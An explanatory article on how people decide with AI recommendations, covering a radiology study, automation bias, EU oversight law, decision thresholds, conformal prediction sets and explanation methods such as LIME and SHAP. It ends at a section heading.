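# AI recommendations with explanations: how a person decides with a model's advice, and how such decisions are evaluated

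## A model recommends and a person decides

In AI-advised decision making, a model recommends and a person makes the final decision on each case. Doctors work this way when software flags a suspicious spot on a scan, as do judges who see a risk score before a bail hearing and loan officers who see a predicted chance of default. The software often also attaches an explanation of why the model made its prediction, which is meant to help people follow good advice and reject bad advice. The underlying problem is older than modern AI, and psychologists were already comparing expert judgement with statistical formulas in the 1950s.

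Take a radiologist who has to say whether a knee scan shows a torn meniscus, the pad of cartilage between the thigh bone and the shin bone. With a model's advice, the work goes like this:

1. A case arrives: a set of MRI images and a letter from the referring doctor. The radiologist has both. The model gets only the images.
2. The model makes a prediction from the images, say a probability of 0.8 that the meniscus has a tear.
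3. The software turns the prediction into a recommendation, such as the words "tear likely", perhaps with the number beside them.
4. A separate method, run after the prediction, may produce an explanation, for instance by colouring the part of the image that weighed most.
5. The radiologist considers all of this and signs a report that says "tear" or "no tear".

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defines the arrangement in two steps. The AI first makes a recommendation and possibly explains it, and the person then decides, using the case itself, the recommendation and any explanation. Because the explanation is optional, an experimenter can remove it and see whether the decisions get worse.

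*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives figures from a study very close to this example. Twelve radiologists from Italian hospitals classified 120 knee lesions on MRI scans. They first gave a judgement unaided, then saw a simulated AI's output and gave a final answer. The radiologists were right 76% of the time unaided and 77% of the time with the AI's advice, while the AI itself was right 80% of the time. Because the AI was simulated, these figures are evidence about how radiologists treat advice of that quality, but little evidence about any product on the market.

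### Full automation and deferral

Under full automation, the model's prediction determines the action. A spam filter, for example, moves a message to the junk folder without anyone looking at it first. If a hospital read its knee scans this way, the model's answer would go straight into the patient's record, and the hospital's decisions would be as accurate as the model, which was right 80% of the time in the Italian study. Any improvement in the model's accuracy would improve the decisions by the same amount. When a radiologist makes the final decision, its accuracy also depends on how the radiologist uses the model's advice. With the same 80% model, the radiologists' final decisions were right 77% of the time, and a model with 85% accuracy might have led to better decisions or changed very little.

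In deferral, the model decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person to decide. Campagner and colleagues credit David Madras and colleagues with the first analysis of how this affects collaboration between people and AI. A simple version passes on every scan where the model's confidence falls below some threshold. A more careful version also considers where the person tends to do well, since there is little point in handing over a difficult scan that radiologists usually get wrong too. According to Campagner and colleagues, De Toni and colleagues showed that it is, in general, computationally infeasible to outperform both the model and the person through deferral.

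Under deferral, either the model or the radiologist decides each case, so the radiologist never has to weigh the model's recommendation against their own judgment. In AI-advised decision making, this weighing is most of the person's task and causes most of the problems.

### Meehl and the broken leg

One reason to keep a radiologist on every case, even if the model is right more often, is that the radiologist may have information that the model lacks.

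This argument goes back to Paul Meehl, an American psychologist whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of predicting how patients, students or prisoners will fare. In clinical prediction, an expert reads the person's file, perhaps interviews them, and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula fitted to past cases produces the forecast. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared the two methods, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert.

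Meehl also described the kind of case in which an expert should predict better than a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. That person can now make a better prediction than the formula. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare in the data.

A person reading a knee scan can have relevant information that the model lacks. If a surgeon stitched the meniscus years ago, the healed repair may still show up on the images as a bright line that looks like a fresh tear. The referral letter mentions the operation, but the letter isn't part of the model's input.

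The broken leg is such a good reason to overrule the formula because the fact is certain and its effect on the outcome is nearly certain. A feeling that a patient is somehow different lacks both kinds of certainty. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl pointed out in *Science* in 1989 that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and that their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

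A person can bring different capabilities to a decision, as well as extra information. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) discusses an account by Hemmer and colleagues that rests on differences between people and models in both information and capabilities. Two readers of the same image can make different mistakes because they process it differently.

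Campagner and colleagues turn Meehl's ideas into statements about probability. Write *x* for "the lesion is there", *a* for "the model says it is there" and *h* for "the radiologist says it is there", with ¬ for "not". What they call Meehl's postulate is that the model does better than the person on both kinds of case:

Pr(*x* ∧ *a*) > Pr(*x* ∧ *h*) and Pr(¬*x* ∧ ¬*a*) > Pr(¬*x* ∧ ¬*h*)

So the model finds more of the lesions and also clears more of the healthy knees. The broken-leg condition is much weaker:

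Pr(*x* ∧ ¬*a* ∧ *h*) > 0 and Pr(¬*x* ∧ *a* ∧ ¬*h*) > 0

The model misses some lesions that the radiologist sees, and it raises some false alarms that the radiologist would rightly dismiss. A model can be better on every average and still be wrong in cases where the person is right. The condition is broader than Meehl's story because it covers every such case, whether the person was right because of private knowledge, a better eye or luck.

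In the knee study such cases were common. The results cover 1,548 readings (rather more than the 1,440 that twelve readers and 120 cases would give). In 223 of them, about one in seven, the radiologist's first answer was right and the model was wrong. In 284 it was the other way round. Here is what the radiologists did when they disagreed with the model:

| Who was right at first | Readings | Radiologist's final answer right | Radiologist's final answer wrong |
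|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist only | 223 | 202 | 21 |
| Model only | 284 | 46 | 238 |

The radiologists nearly always kept their own answer, which helped them in the first row and hurt them in the second. Altogether, they kept their answer over the model's in 440 readings, and the model was right in 238 of them. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned of this pattern, though the margin here is modest.

### Accountability and automation bias

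A second reason for keeping a person is that someone should answer for the decision. Ferrario and colleagues note that research on human-AI teams usually leaves out full automation for this reason. In these teams, the AI provides its output and the person stays accountable for what happens next. For example, a radiologist signs the report, the patient can ask for reasons, and a medical board can discipline the radiologist for carelessness. A software company may be liable for a faulty product, but that doesn't give the patient someone who looked at this particular knee and can defend the diagnosis.

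The argument works only if the person actually judges the case. Fok and Weld point out that in many experiments the AI was far better than the people it advised, and people did better with advice mostly by agreeing with it more. If that is all that happens, they ask, why not let the AI operate on its own? They think it is arguably naive to call blind trust oversight.

Oversight can fail because of what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong suggestion. For example, a radiologist about to write "no tear" sees the model's suggestion, "tear likely", and changes the report. In an error of omission, the machine doesn't flag a problem and the person, relying on it, fails to look. A radiologist who expects the software to flag everything might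 miss a small fracture that it was not built to find.

Much of the early research came from aviation. In a flight simulator experiment of the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a false engine warning, and all of them shut the engine down, though they said in interviews that they would not do so based on such an alert. Researchers usually explain why people rely too much on machines by some mix of three causes: people prefer the option that takes less thought, they think machines analyze better than they do, and they make less effort when they share a task. Experts also rely too much on machines, and a very reliable machine can worsen the problem because people learn to stop checking after months of good advice.

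People who get advice from a machine don't always trust it too much. In the knee study, radiologists abandoned only 21 of the 223 correct first answers, about 9%, in response to wrong advice, and they kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 84% of the time. This may be partly because they had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's advice.

### What European law requires

The third reason is legal. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human step in.

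Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It would plausibly apply to a hospital that sent out machine diagnoses no one had read, but not to one where radiologists actually made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score, as the German agency SCHUFA does, is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By that reasoning, adding a person who merely passes the score along may not be enough to avoid the article.

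Article 22 may change. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), by the European digital rights group EDRi, describes the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions, and the European Commission has proposed changing that structure. An early compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the proposed change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council had agreed its position and would enter negotiations on the final law. The existing article remains in force until those negotiations finish.

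Under the current text of the EU AI Act, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must build high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, particularly when the system provides recommendations for human decisions.

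None of these oversight duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Software that reads knee scans will usually fall in the second group. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that most diagnostic imaging software needs an outside body's assessment under the medical device rules, which automatically makes it high-risk. Legislators postponed both dates by a year or more in an amendment signed on 8 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They did so partly because the technical standards were not ready, as the European Parliament's *AI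 Act* (2025) briefing notes in its October 2026 update.

A duty to enable awareness may not achieve much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on providers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A radiologist with a hundred scans to read by evening may know about automation bias and still not have time to check the model's advice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among countries outside Europe that already require some human involvement in AI-driven decisions, though in less specific terms than the Act.

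### Better than either alone?

A law can require a radiologist to review a model's recommendations without making the diagnoses any better. Measuring whether they improve means comparing the radiologist and model together with each of them alone. If the radiologist does as well alone, the model's advice added nothing. If the model does as well alone, the hospital needs another reason to keep a person on every case, such as accountability or an ability to catch the few errors that would do the most harm. A plain accuracy figure would not reveal that ability, because it gives a missed tear and a false alarm equal weight.

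Researchers use the term "complementary performance" for cases where the assisted person does better than both the person alone and the model alone. In the knee study, assisted radiologists scored 77%, slightly above the 76% for radiologists alone but below the model's 80%. Campagner and colleagues looked at seven sets of clinical results in all. Assisted clinicians did better than both the clinicians alone and the model alone in three of them, and scored between the two in the other four, as the knee radiologists did.

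The decisions could have been much more accurate. In 1,465 of the 1,548 knee readings, at least one of the two answers, the radiologist's first or the model's, was correct. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right about 95% of the time.

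## Turning a prediction into a recommendation

Suppose a model puts the chance of a torn meniscus at 0.3 for a patient with knee pain. Software that reports the more likely answer would show "no tear". But whether the patient should see a surgeon also depends on how bad it would be to miss a tear compared with sending someone to a surgeon unnecessarily, and the model's probability doesn't measure either harm.

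### From a probability to an action

Write *p* for the probability of a tear, *M* for the cost of missing one and *F* for the cost of a needless referral. If the patient stays home, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. If the patient goes to the surgeon, it is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Referral is the better choice when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same formula from the benefit of treating a sick person and the harm of treating a healthy one. Only the ratio of the two matters, so nobody has to put an absolute value on the harm of a missed tear. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, a missed cancer does four times as much harm as an unnecessary invasive procedure, so the threshold is 1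 / (1 + 4), or 0.2.

With the same ratio for the knee, the expected loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for keeping the patient at home and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for a referral. The software should recommend the referral, even though 70% of such patients have no tear. If the action is instead an operation, and operating on a healthy knee is twice as bad as leaving a tear alone for now, the threshold rises to 2/3. The same prediction of 0.3 then leads to the recommendation "don't operate".

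Doctors and patients can reasonably disagree about how much worse a missed cancer is than an unneeded biopsy. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, which means a missed cancer counts as nine times as bad as an unneeded biopsy. A patient with young children might want a lower threshold, and one who dreads invasive procedures might want a higher one. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert. A missed cancer counts about 19 times as much as an unneeded check at 5%, and about 2.3 times as much at 30%. A sample with a predicted risk of 15% would be sent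 to the expert at the lower threshold but not at the higher one.

The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. In another example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. For patients with a 10% risk of heart attack, the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point, which only offsets the harm, so the drug is worth taking only above a 10% risk. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%.

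Developers often set a software threshold without considering how much harm each kind of error does. *Comprehensive deep learning-assisted multi-condition analysis of knee MRI studies* (Vuskov, Hermans and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that checks a knee scan for 23 conditions. Its cut-offs were set with Youden's *J*, which maximizes the sum of two shares: true cases caught and knees without the condition cleared. If the model's probabilities are accurate, this makes each threshold equal to the condition's prevalence. Tears of the inner meniscus appeared in 28.6% of the scans in the main dataset, so a miss would count 2.5 times as much as a false alarm. Tears of the inner ligament appeared in 2.7%, and that rarity alone would make a miss count more than 35 times as much as a false alarm.

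### What appears on the screen

The designer also has to decide how much of the prediction to show. Say the model considers four explanations for a patient's knee pain and gives a meniscus tear 50%, cartilage damage 30%, a ligament injury 12% and no injury 8%. The same prediction could reach the doctor in any of these forms:

| Form of advice | What the doctor sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
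| Bare label | Meniscus tear | That the chance is only even |
| Label with a confidence score | Meniscus tear, 50% | How the other 50% divides up |
| Full probabilities | All four diagnoses with their percentages | What to do about them |
| Prediction set | Meniscus tear or cartilage damage | Which of the two is likelier |
| Narrowed choice of actions | Physiotherapy or referral, with other options blocked | The diagnosis behind the options |

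A bare label is the quickest to read, but a doctor who weighs the errors differently from the designer can't use it to redo the calculation. In the study by Vuskov and colleagues, trainee radiologists saw a form with "yes" or "no" already filled in for each condition, and they could change these answers. A green, yellow or red mark showed how well the model generally did on that condition. A green mark beside "meniscus extrusion: yes" would therefore look the same on a clear scan and a borderline one. A confidence score for the individual scan would distinguish them, if the score is accurate.

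### When 30% means 30%

A model is calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. The threshold formula requires calibration. A model that ranks patients well can still give harmful advice if its probabilities are wrong. Vickers and colleagues consider dividing all of a cancer model's predictions by ten. The patients would stay in the same order, so any measure of ranking would be unchanged, but a man whose risk is really 40% would be told it was 4% and would skip the biopsy.

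Neural networks are often miscalibrated. Their last step turns raw scores into numbers that add up to one and look like probabilities, but nothing in that step makes them match how often the predictions come true. Engineers can correct the numbers afterwards using cases with known answers, though this takes a lot of data when there are many possible diagnoses. Calibration is also a poor measure of how useful a model is. If 29% of patients have a tear, a model that gives every patient 29% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the doctor work out which patients have one.

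Applying the threshold is also harder when the doctor has information that the model lacks. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a model is calibrated only with respect to the information it has. The patient with the stitched meniscus is an example, because the old repair looks like a fresh tear. Among all knees that get a score of 0.8, 80% may well have a tear, but the share could be far lower among those with an old repair. A radiologist who has read about the repair in the referral letter should apply the threshold to that lower figure, which isn't shown on the screen.

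Hullman and colleagues argue that if the person has no extra information, full automation should produce the best decisions, and the remaining task is to persuade the person to trust the model. So calibrated probabilities are safest to follow when the person has the least to add.

### Building a prediction set

A prediction set lists several possible answers and comes with a promise about how often the right one will be among them. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced. Hullman and colleagues set out the standard recipe. For a rate of 90%, it goes like this:

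1. Set aside some cases with known answers that the model did not train on, say 99 of them.
2. Give each case a score: one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model gave the truth little chance.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the 90th. Say it is 0.75.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis that would score 0.75 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.25.

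For the knee above, the recipe gives "meniscus tear or cartilage damage". It works because the new patient's true diagnosis also has a score. If the patient comes from the same population as the 99 earlier cases, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model is uncalibrated or poor, though a poor model produces longer lists.

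The guarantee holds on average over many patients. The sets might contain the right answer for 97% of young patients and only 75% of old ones, and the guarantee may fail altogether if the hospital buys a new scanner. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a patient with one of four diseases and a 95% set containing B and D, and interprets this as a 95% probability that the patient has B or D. Hullman and colleagues warn against this reading, because the 95% describes how often the method's sets contain the right answer over the long run, not the probability that any one set does.

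A set also doesn't account for how serious each mistake would be. Suppose a ligament injury is worth a further test at any probability above 10%. The model gives it 12%, so the test is justified, but the injury isn't in the set. A doctor who looked only at the set would miss the need for the test.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial of whether sets help people in practice. The 450 participants did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. They got no help, the model's top three answers, or a conformal set. The researchers matched the sets to the top-three lists so that both contained the right answer about equally often. The sets were shorter on average, at 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and shrank to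 a single answer when the model was confident.

People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with lists of three on every task. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with lists of three, but the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time. The model's top answer also beat the assisted participants at classifying names. Cresswell and colleagues never showed participants the model's ranking or scores, so the trial shows that a conformal set works better than a plain list of three, but doesn't test it against a label with a good confidence score.

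Whether prediction sets help also depends on the cases. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) reports an online experiment in which 600 people labelled images. On images like those the model had trained on, people did worse with prediction sets than with a list of the model's top answers. On unfamiliar images, where the model made more mistakes, they did better with the sets. A hospital that mostly sees ordinary cases might therefore lose accuracy overall by switching to sets, even if accuracy improved on unusual cases.

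### Narrowing the choice of actions

Participants in Cresswell's trial could pick an answer outside the set. A stricter design limits the person to the options the software allows. The person then no longer has to work out when to trust the model, which people find difficult, but also can't overrule it completely.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this on a task where each decision affects the next. They recruited 1,600 people online, who each played ten rounds of a wildfire-fighting game on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player chose one burning tile to put out, while the other fires could spread to nearby healthy tiles. The score was the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

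An AI agent trained to play the game rated every burning tile as a target on a scale from 0 to 1. The software added a little random noise to the ratings, then let the player choose only among tiles rated within ε of the best one. At ε = 1 the player could choose any burning tile, while at ε = 0 there was almost no choice. The researchers tried dozens of values in between.

The agent playing alone did much better than people playing alone. With the best value of ε, around 0.1, people did 29.65% better than without help and 2.31% better than the agent. The game measures results in tiles lost, so the first figure means players lost roughly 30% fewer tiles. Most of that gain came from bringing people up to the agent's level, and the players' own judgement added the rest.

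That last margin is statistically significant but small, and picking the best of many settings after seeing the results tends to overstate its advantage. Straitouri and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one toy game. Blocked options would be more serious in a hospital. If the software had excluded "leave it alone" for the patient with the old repair, the radiologist who knew about the operation could not have acted on that knowledge.

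The right value of ε depends on how people play, so it has to be found in trials with them. Straitouri and colleagues prove that a small change in ε can change the average result only by a limited amount. A search can therefore test a few values, drop the ranges that do badly and test more values in the rest.

### Why the best predictor may not be the best adviser

A model's advice helps only when it changes a person's wrong decision into a right one. If the person would have got the case right anyway, a correct prediction adds nothing, although it would matter as much as any other with the same stakes if the model were deciding alone. A designer might therefore accept lower accuracy on cases that people handle easily if that improves accuracy on cases they get wrong.

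McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, ran an experiment based on this idea, asking 1,083 people online to make 25 hiring decisions each. Every applicant was either good or bad, and participants could earn a $2 bonus for a correct decision. The two kinds of error cost the same, so the threshold was one half.

The participant knew which job the applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All applicants for engineering were good, as were 60% of those for sales and 40% of those for communications. An ideal decision maker with either piece of information alone would be right 76% of the time. Participants could see the rule their algorithm followed and a chart of the whole applicant pool.

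The "predictive" algorithm recommended hiring an applicant whenever at least half of the applicants with the same personality type were good. This is the best rule for an algorithm that decides alone. The "complementary" algorithm left engineers out of the calculation, on the assumption that people would hire them whatever it recommended. Its advice differed only for type E. About 60% of all type E applicants are good, so the predictive algorithm recommended hiring them. But fewer than half of the type E applicants who aren't engineers are good, so the complementary algorithm recommended against hiring anyone of type E.

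Two further versions, called "triage", stayed silent on types B and C and left those decisions to the participant.

| Advice | Type A | Types B, C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions | Went against advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | Reject | Hire | Hire | Reject | 81.6% | 25.6% |
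| Triage | Reject | No advice | Hire | Hire | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary triage | Reject | No advice | Hire | Reject | 80.1% | 28.2% |

With predictive advice, people did about as well as the predictive algorithm would have done alone. They did clearly better with complementary advice, and also better than people without help. Yet the complementary algorithm is the worse predictor. It rejects all type E applicants, who make up a fifth of the total. Rejecting them is right 40% of the time, while accepting them would be right 60% of the time, so the complementary algorithm alone would score 72% instead of 76%. People also went against its advice more often, and many of those decisions were correct because they overruled it to hire engineers.

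For an ideal decision maker, complementary triage would have been the best of the four. Real participants did slightly better with the simpler complementary rule, but the difference was within the margin of error. Of the 961 people who received advice, 376 got at least one question about their algorithm wrong. Among them, the differences between the algorithms were mostly too small to distinguish from noise. The differences were larger among those who answered every question correctly.

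The experiment was a favourable setting for complementary advice. One group of applicants was always good and everyone knew it, so McLaughlin and Spiess could predict where people would need no help, whereas a hospital has no record of what its radiologists know. The researchers also knew the full make-up of the applicant pool and worked out the rules from it without training a model.

For that more realistic situation, McLaughlin and Spiess propose learning from people's mistakes. The designer collects decisions that people made without advice, estimates how often they were wrong in each kind of case, and recommends the opposite choice where mistakes are common enough. The threshold depends on how likely people are to follow advice when they would otherwise have been wrong, compared with when they would have been right. Applied to the participants who got no advice, the method produces the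 complementary rule only if the designer assumes people are roughly four times as likely to follow advice when they would otherwise have been wrong. If the designer assumes they are only twice as likely, it produces the predictive rule. The designer can't tell from unaided decisions which assumption is true, and so has to try out different advice on people.

Another option is to leave the prediction unchanged and train a second model to point out what the prediction misses. *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to pick out findings in a text that would improve a decision beyond an existing recommendation. Training rewarded the model for a finding only if an ideal decision maker who already had the recommendation would do better with the finding as well.

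In a follow-up experiment, 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw the conversation and a recommendation, which was the verdict of one demographic group of human raters. The right answer was the majority verdict of all raters. With only this information, people were right 49.8% of the time. When they also saw a strong model's direct predictions, which carried the most information about the right answer, they were right 48.2% of the time. Adding the complementary findings raised accuracy to 60.9%.

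People who start out no better than chance have a lot of room to improve, and each participant judged only seven conversations with each kind of help. Still, the strong model's predictions contained enough information to raise accuracy, and people failed to use it. Guo and colleagues suggest that people may need such information in a form they can interpret, such as a named finding they can look for in the conversation.

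## How explanations are produced after the prediction

Guo and colleagues gave people findings about the conversation they had to judge. Most explanations that come with a recommendation are about the model instead. Researchers call these explanations post-hoc because they come after the prediction, and local because each covers a single prediction, not the whole model.

The methods are easiest to compare on a very small model. One made-up example predicts the chance of a torn meniscus from two facts in a patient's record: whether the patient twisted the knee and whether the knee locks when it bends.

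| | Knee locks | Knee doesn't lock |
|---|---|---|
| Twisted | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Not twisted | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The model predicts 0.8 for a patient with both twisting and locking, and the doctor wants to know why. Twisting alone adds 0.2 to the lowest prediction and locking alone adds 0.1, but together they add 0.7. There is no obvious way to divide the 0.7 between them, and different explanation methods divide it differently.

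### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model, so it only needs to send the model inputs and read the outputs. It goes like this:

1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a letter, patches of a scan or facts in a record.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by removing parts at random. On an image, this means greying out patches.
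3. Run the model on each copy and note the prediction.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, that reproduces those predictions as well as it can.
6. Show the person the parts and their weights.

In symbols, the explanation of a case *x* is

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, π*ₓ*) + Ω(*g*) ]

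Here *f* is the model, *G* is a family of simple models and *g* is one candidate. *L* measures how poorly *g* approximates *f* near the case. For each copy, it takes the squared difference between the two predictions, multiplies it by the closeness weight π*ₓ*, and adds up the results. Ω is a penalty for complexity. In practice, it is often a fixed limit, such as ten parts.

For the patient with the twisted, locking knee, there are only four versions of the record to try. If all four count equally, LIME gives twisting a weight of 0.40 and locking 0.30, and the simple model predicts 0.70 for the patient, compared with the real model's 0.80. If a copy with one fact removed counts a third as much as the original, and the copy with both removed counts a ninth as much, the weights for twisting and locking become 0.50 and 0.40, and the prediction improves to 0.775. This simple model approximates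 the real one well near the patient's case but badly further away. For someone with neither fact, it predicts −0.125, which is impossible for a probability.

The explanation depends on how quickly the weights fall off with distance, which somebody has to choose, and on the parts the input is divided into. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". Greying out patches of a photograph can't explain that prediction, because the sepia tone covers the whole image.

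### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which takes its method from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute more together than apart. SHAP treats the features of the case as the players and the difference between this prediction and the average one as the winnings.

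The contribution of feature *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ over *S* of [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

*M* is the number of features, and *S* runs through every set of features that leaves out *i*. *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The second bracket is the change in that prediction when *i* becomes known too. The first bracket weights this change by the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

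Suppose half of all patients have twisted the knee, half have a knee that locks, and neither fact makes the other more likely. The average prediction is then 0.35. It rises to 0.55 if only the twist is known, to 0.50 if only the locking is known, and to 0.80 with both. With two features there are two orders:

| Order | Change from twisting | Change from locking |
|---|---|---|
| Twisting first | 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25 |
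| Locking first | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The doctor sees a starting value of 0.35, a bar of 0.25 for twisting and a bar of 0.20 for locking, which add up to the prediction of 0.80. LIME's weights don't have to add up this way. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only weights that add up to the prediction, give nothing to a missing feature, and never fall when a model changes so that the feature contributes more. These rules divide the credit fairly, but a fair division can still leave out how the model works. For the knee, the bars don't show that twisting and locking reinforce each other.

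With 20 features there are over a million possible sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them. It also needs a definition of "not known". The common shortcut fills in the missing features with values from other patients, as if all features were independent. If nearly everyone with a locking knee had also twisted it, the software would still run the model on patients with a locking knee and no twist, a combination that is rare in reality, and those predictions would affect the bars.

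For the same prediction, LIME gives weights of 0.50 and 0.40, and SHAP gives 0.25 and 0.20. Neither result is a mistake, because LIME's weights measure roughly how far the prediction falls when a fact is removed, while SHAP's measure how far the fact moved the prediction from the average patient's prediction.

### Counterfactuals, similar cases and written reasons

Gradient-based methods need access to a neural network's internals. They calculate how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each input and colour the image accordingly. Saliency maps and Grad-CAM are two such methods, and they produce many of the coloured scans that radiologists see.

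*When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) defines a counterfactual explanation as one that shows the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different outcome. If the knee software reports "tear likely" for predictions above 0.5, removing the locking from the input would lower the prediction to 0.3 and change the report. Removing the twist would also change it, so the designer has to choose which change to show. The model would predict no tear if the knee didn't lock, but freeing the knee wouldn't mend a tear. Counterfactuals are perhaps most useful to the person affected by the decision, such as a loan applicant who learns how much more income the bank's model would have required.

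Example-based explanations show past cases. A nearest-neighbour method searches the training data for the cases most like the new one and displays them with their known answers. A prototype method compares the new case with a few typical examples of each class. A radiologist might see three earlier scans that all turned out to show tears. Unlike a bar chart, these scans provide some evidence from outside the model. How much they help depends on whether the software's measure of similarity is medically relevant, since the scans might match because they came from the same machine.

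A language model can also write out its reasons in sentences. Some models write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning before the answer, and any model can write an explanation afterwards if asked.

| Method | What goes in | What the person sees | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | The case, altered copies and the model's prediction for each | A few parts of the case with weights | What does the prediction depend on, close to this case? |
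| SHAP | The case, a set of background cases and the model's predictions | Contributions that add up to the prediction | What moved the prediction away from the average? |
| Gradient map | The case and the network's internals | A coloured image | Where would a tiny change alter the output most? |
| Counterfactual | The case, the model and a rule about what may change | An altered case with a different outcome | What would have had to be different? |
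| Similar cases | The case, past cases and a measure of similarity | Past cases with their answers | Which known cases does this one resemble? |
| Written reasons | The case and a prompt | A paragraph of text | What reasons does the model give for its answer? |

### A reason for the prediction is not evidence that it is right

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its 20 training photos stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the other two mislabeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 3 trusted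 it and 25 mentioned snow.

The explanations exposed a bad model, which helps anyone deciding whether to use it, but they help much less with a single photo. "Because of the snow" explains both the correct prediction about a wolf in snow and the wrong one about the husky. Similarly, a map that colours the bright line on a knee scan would correctly show what the model had responded to, but it would look the same for a fresh tear and a healed repair.

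An explanation can therefore describe the model accurately even when the prediction is wrong. Fok and Weld argue that this accuracy is largely irrelevant to the decision, and that what matters is whether the explanation helps the person check the answer. Accuracy still matters to developers and regulators, who have to judge the model itself.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

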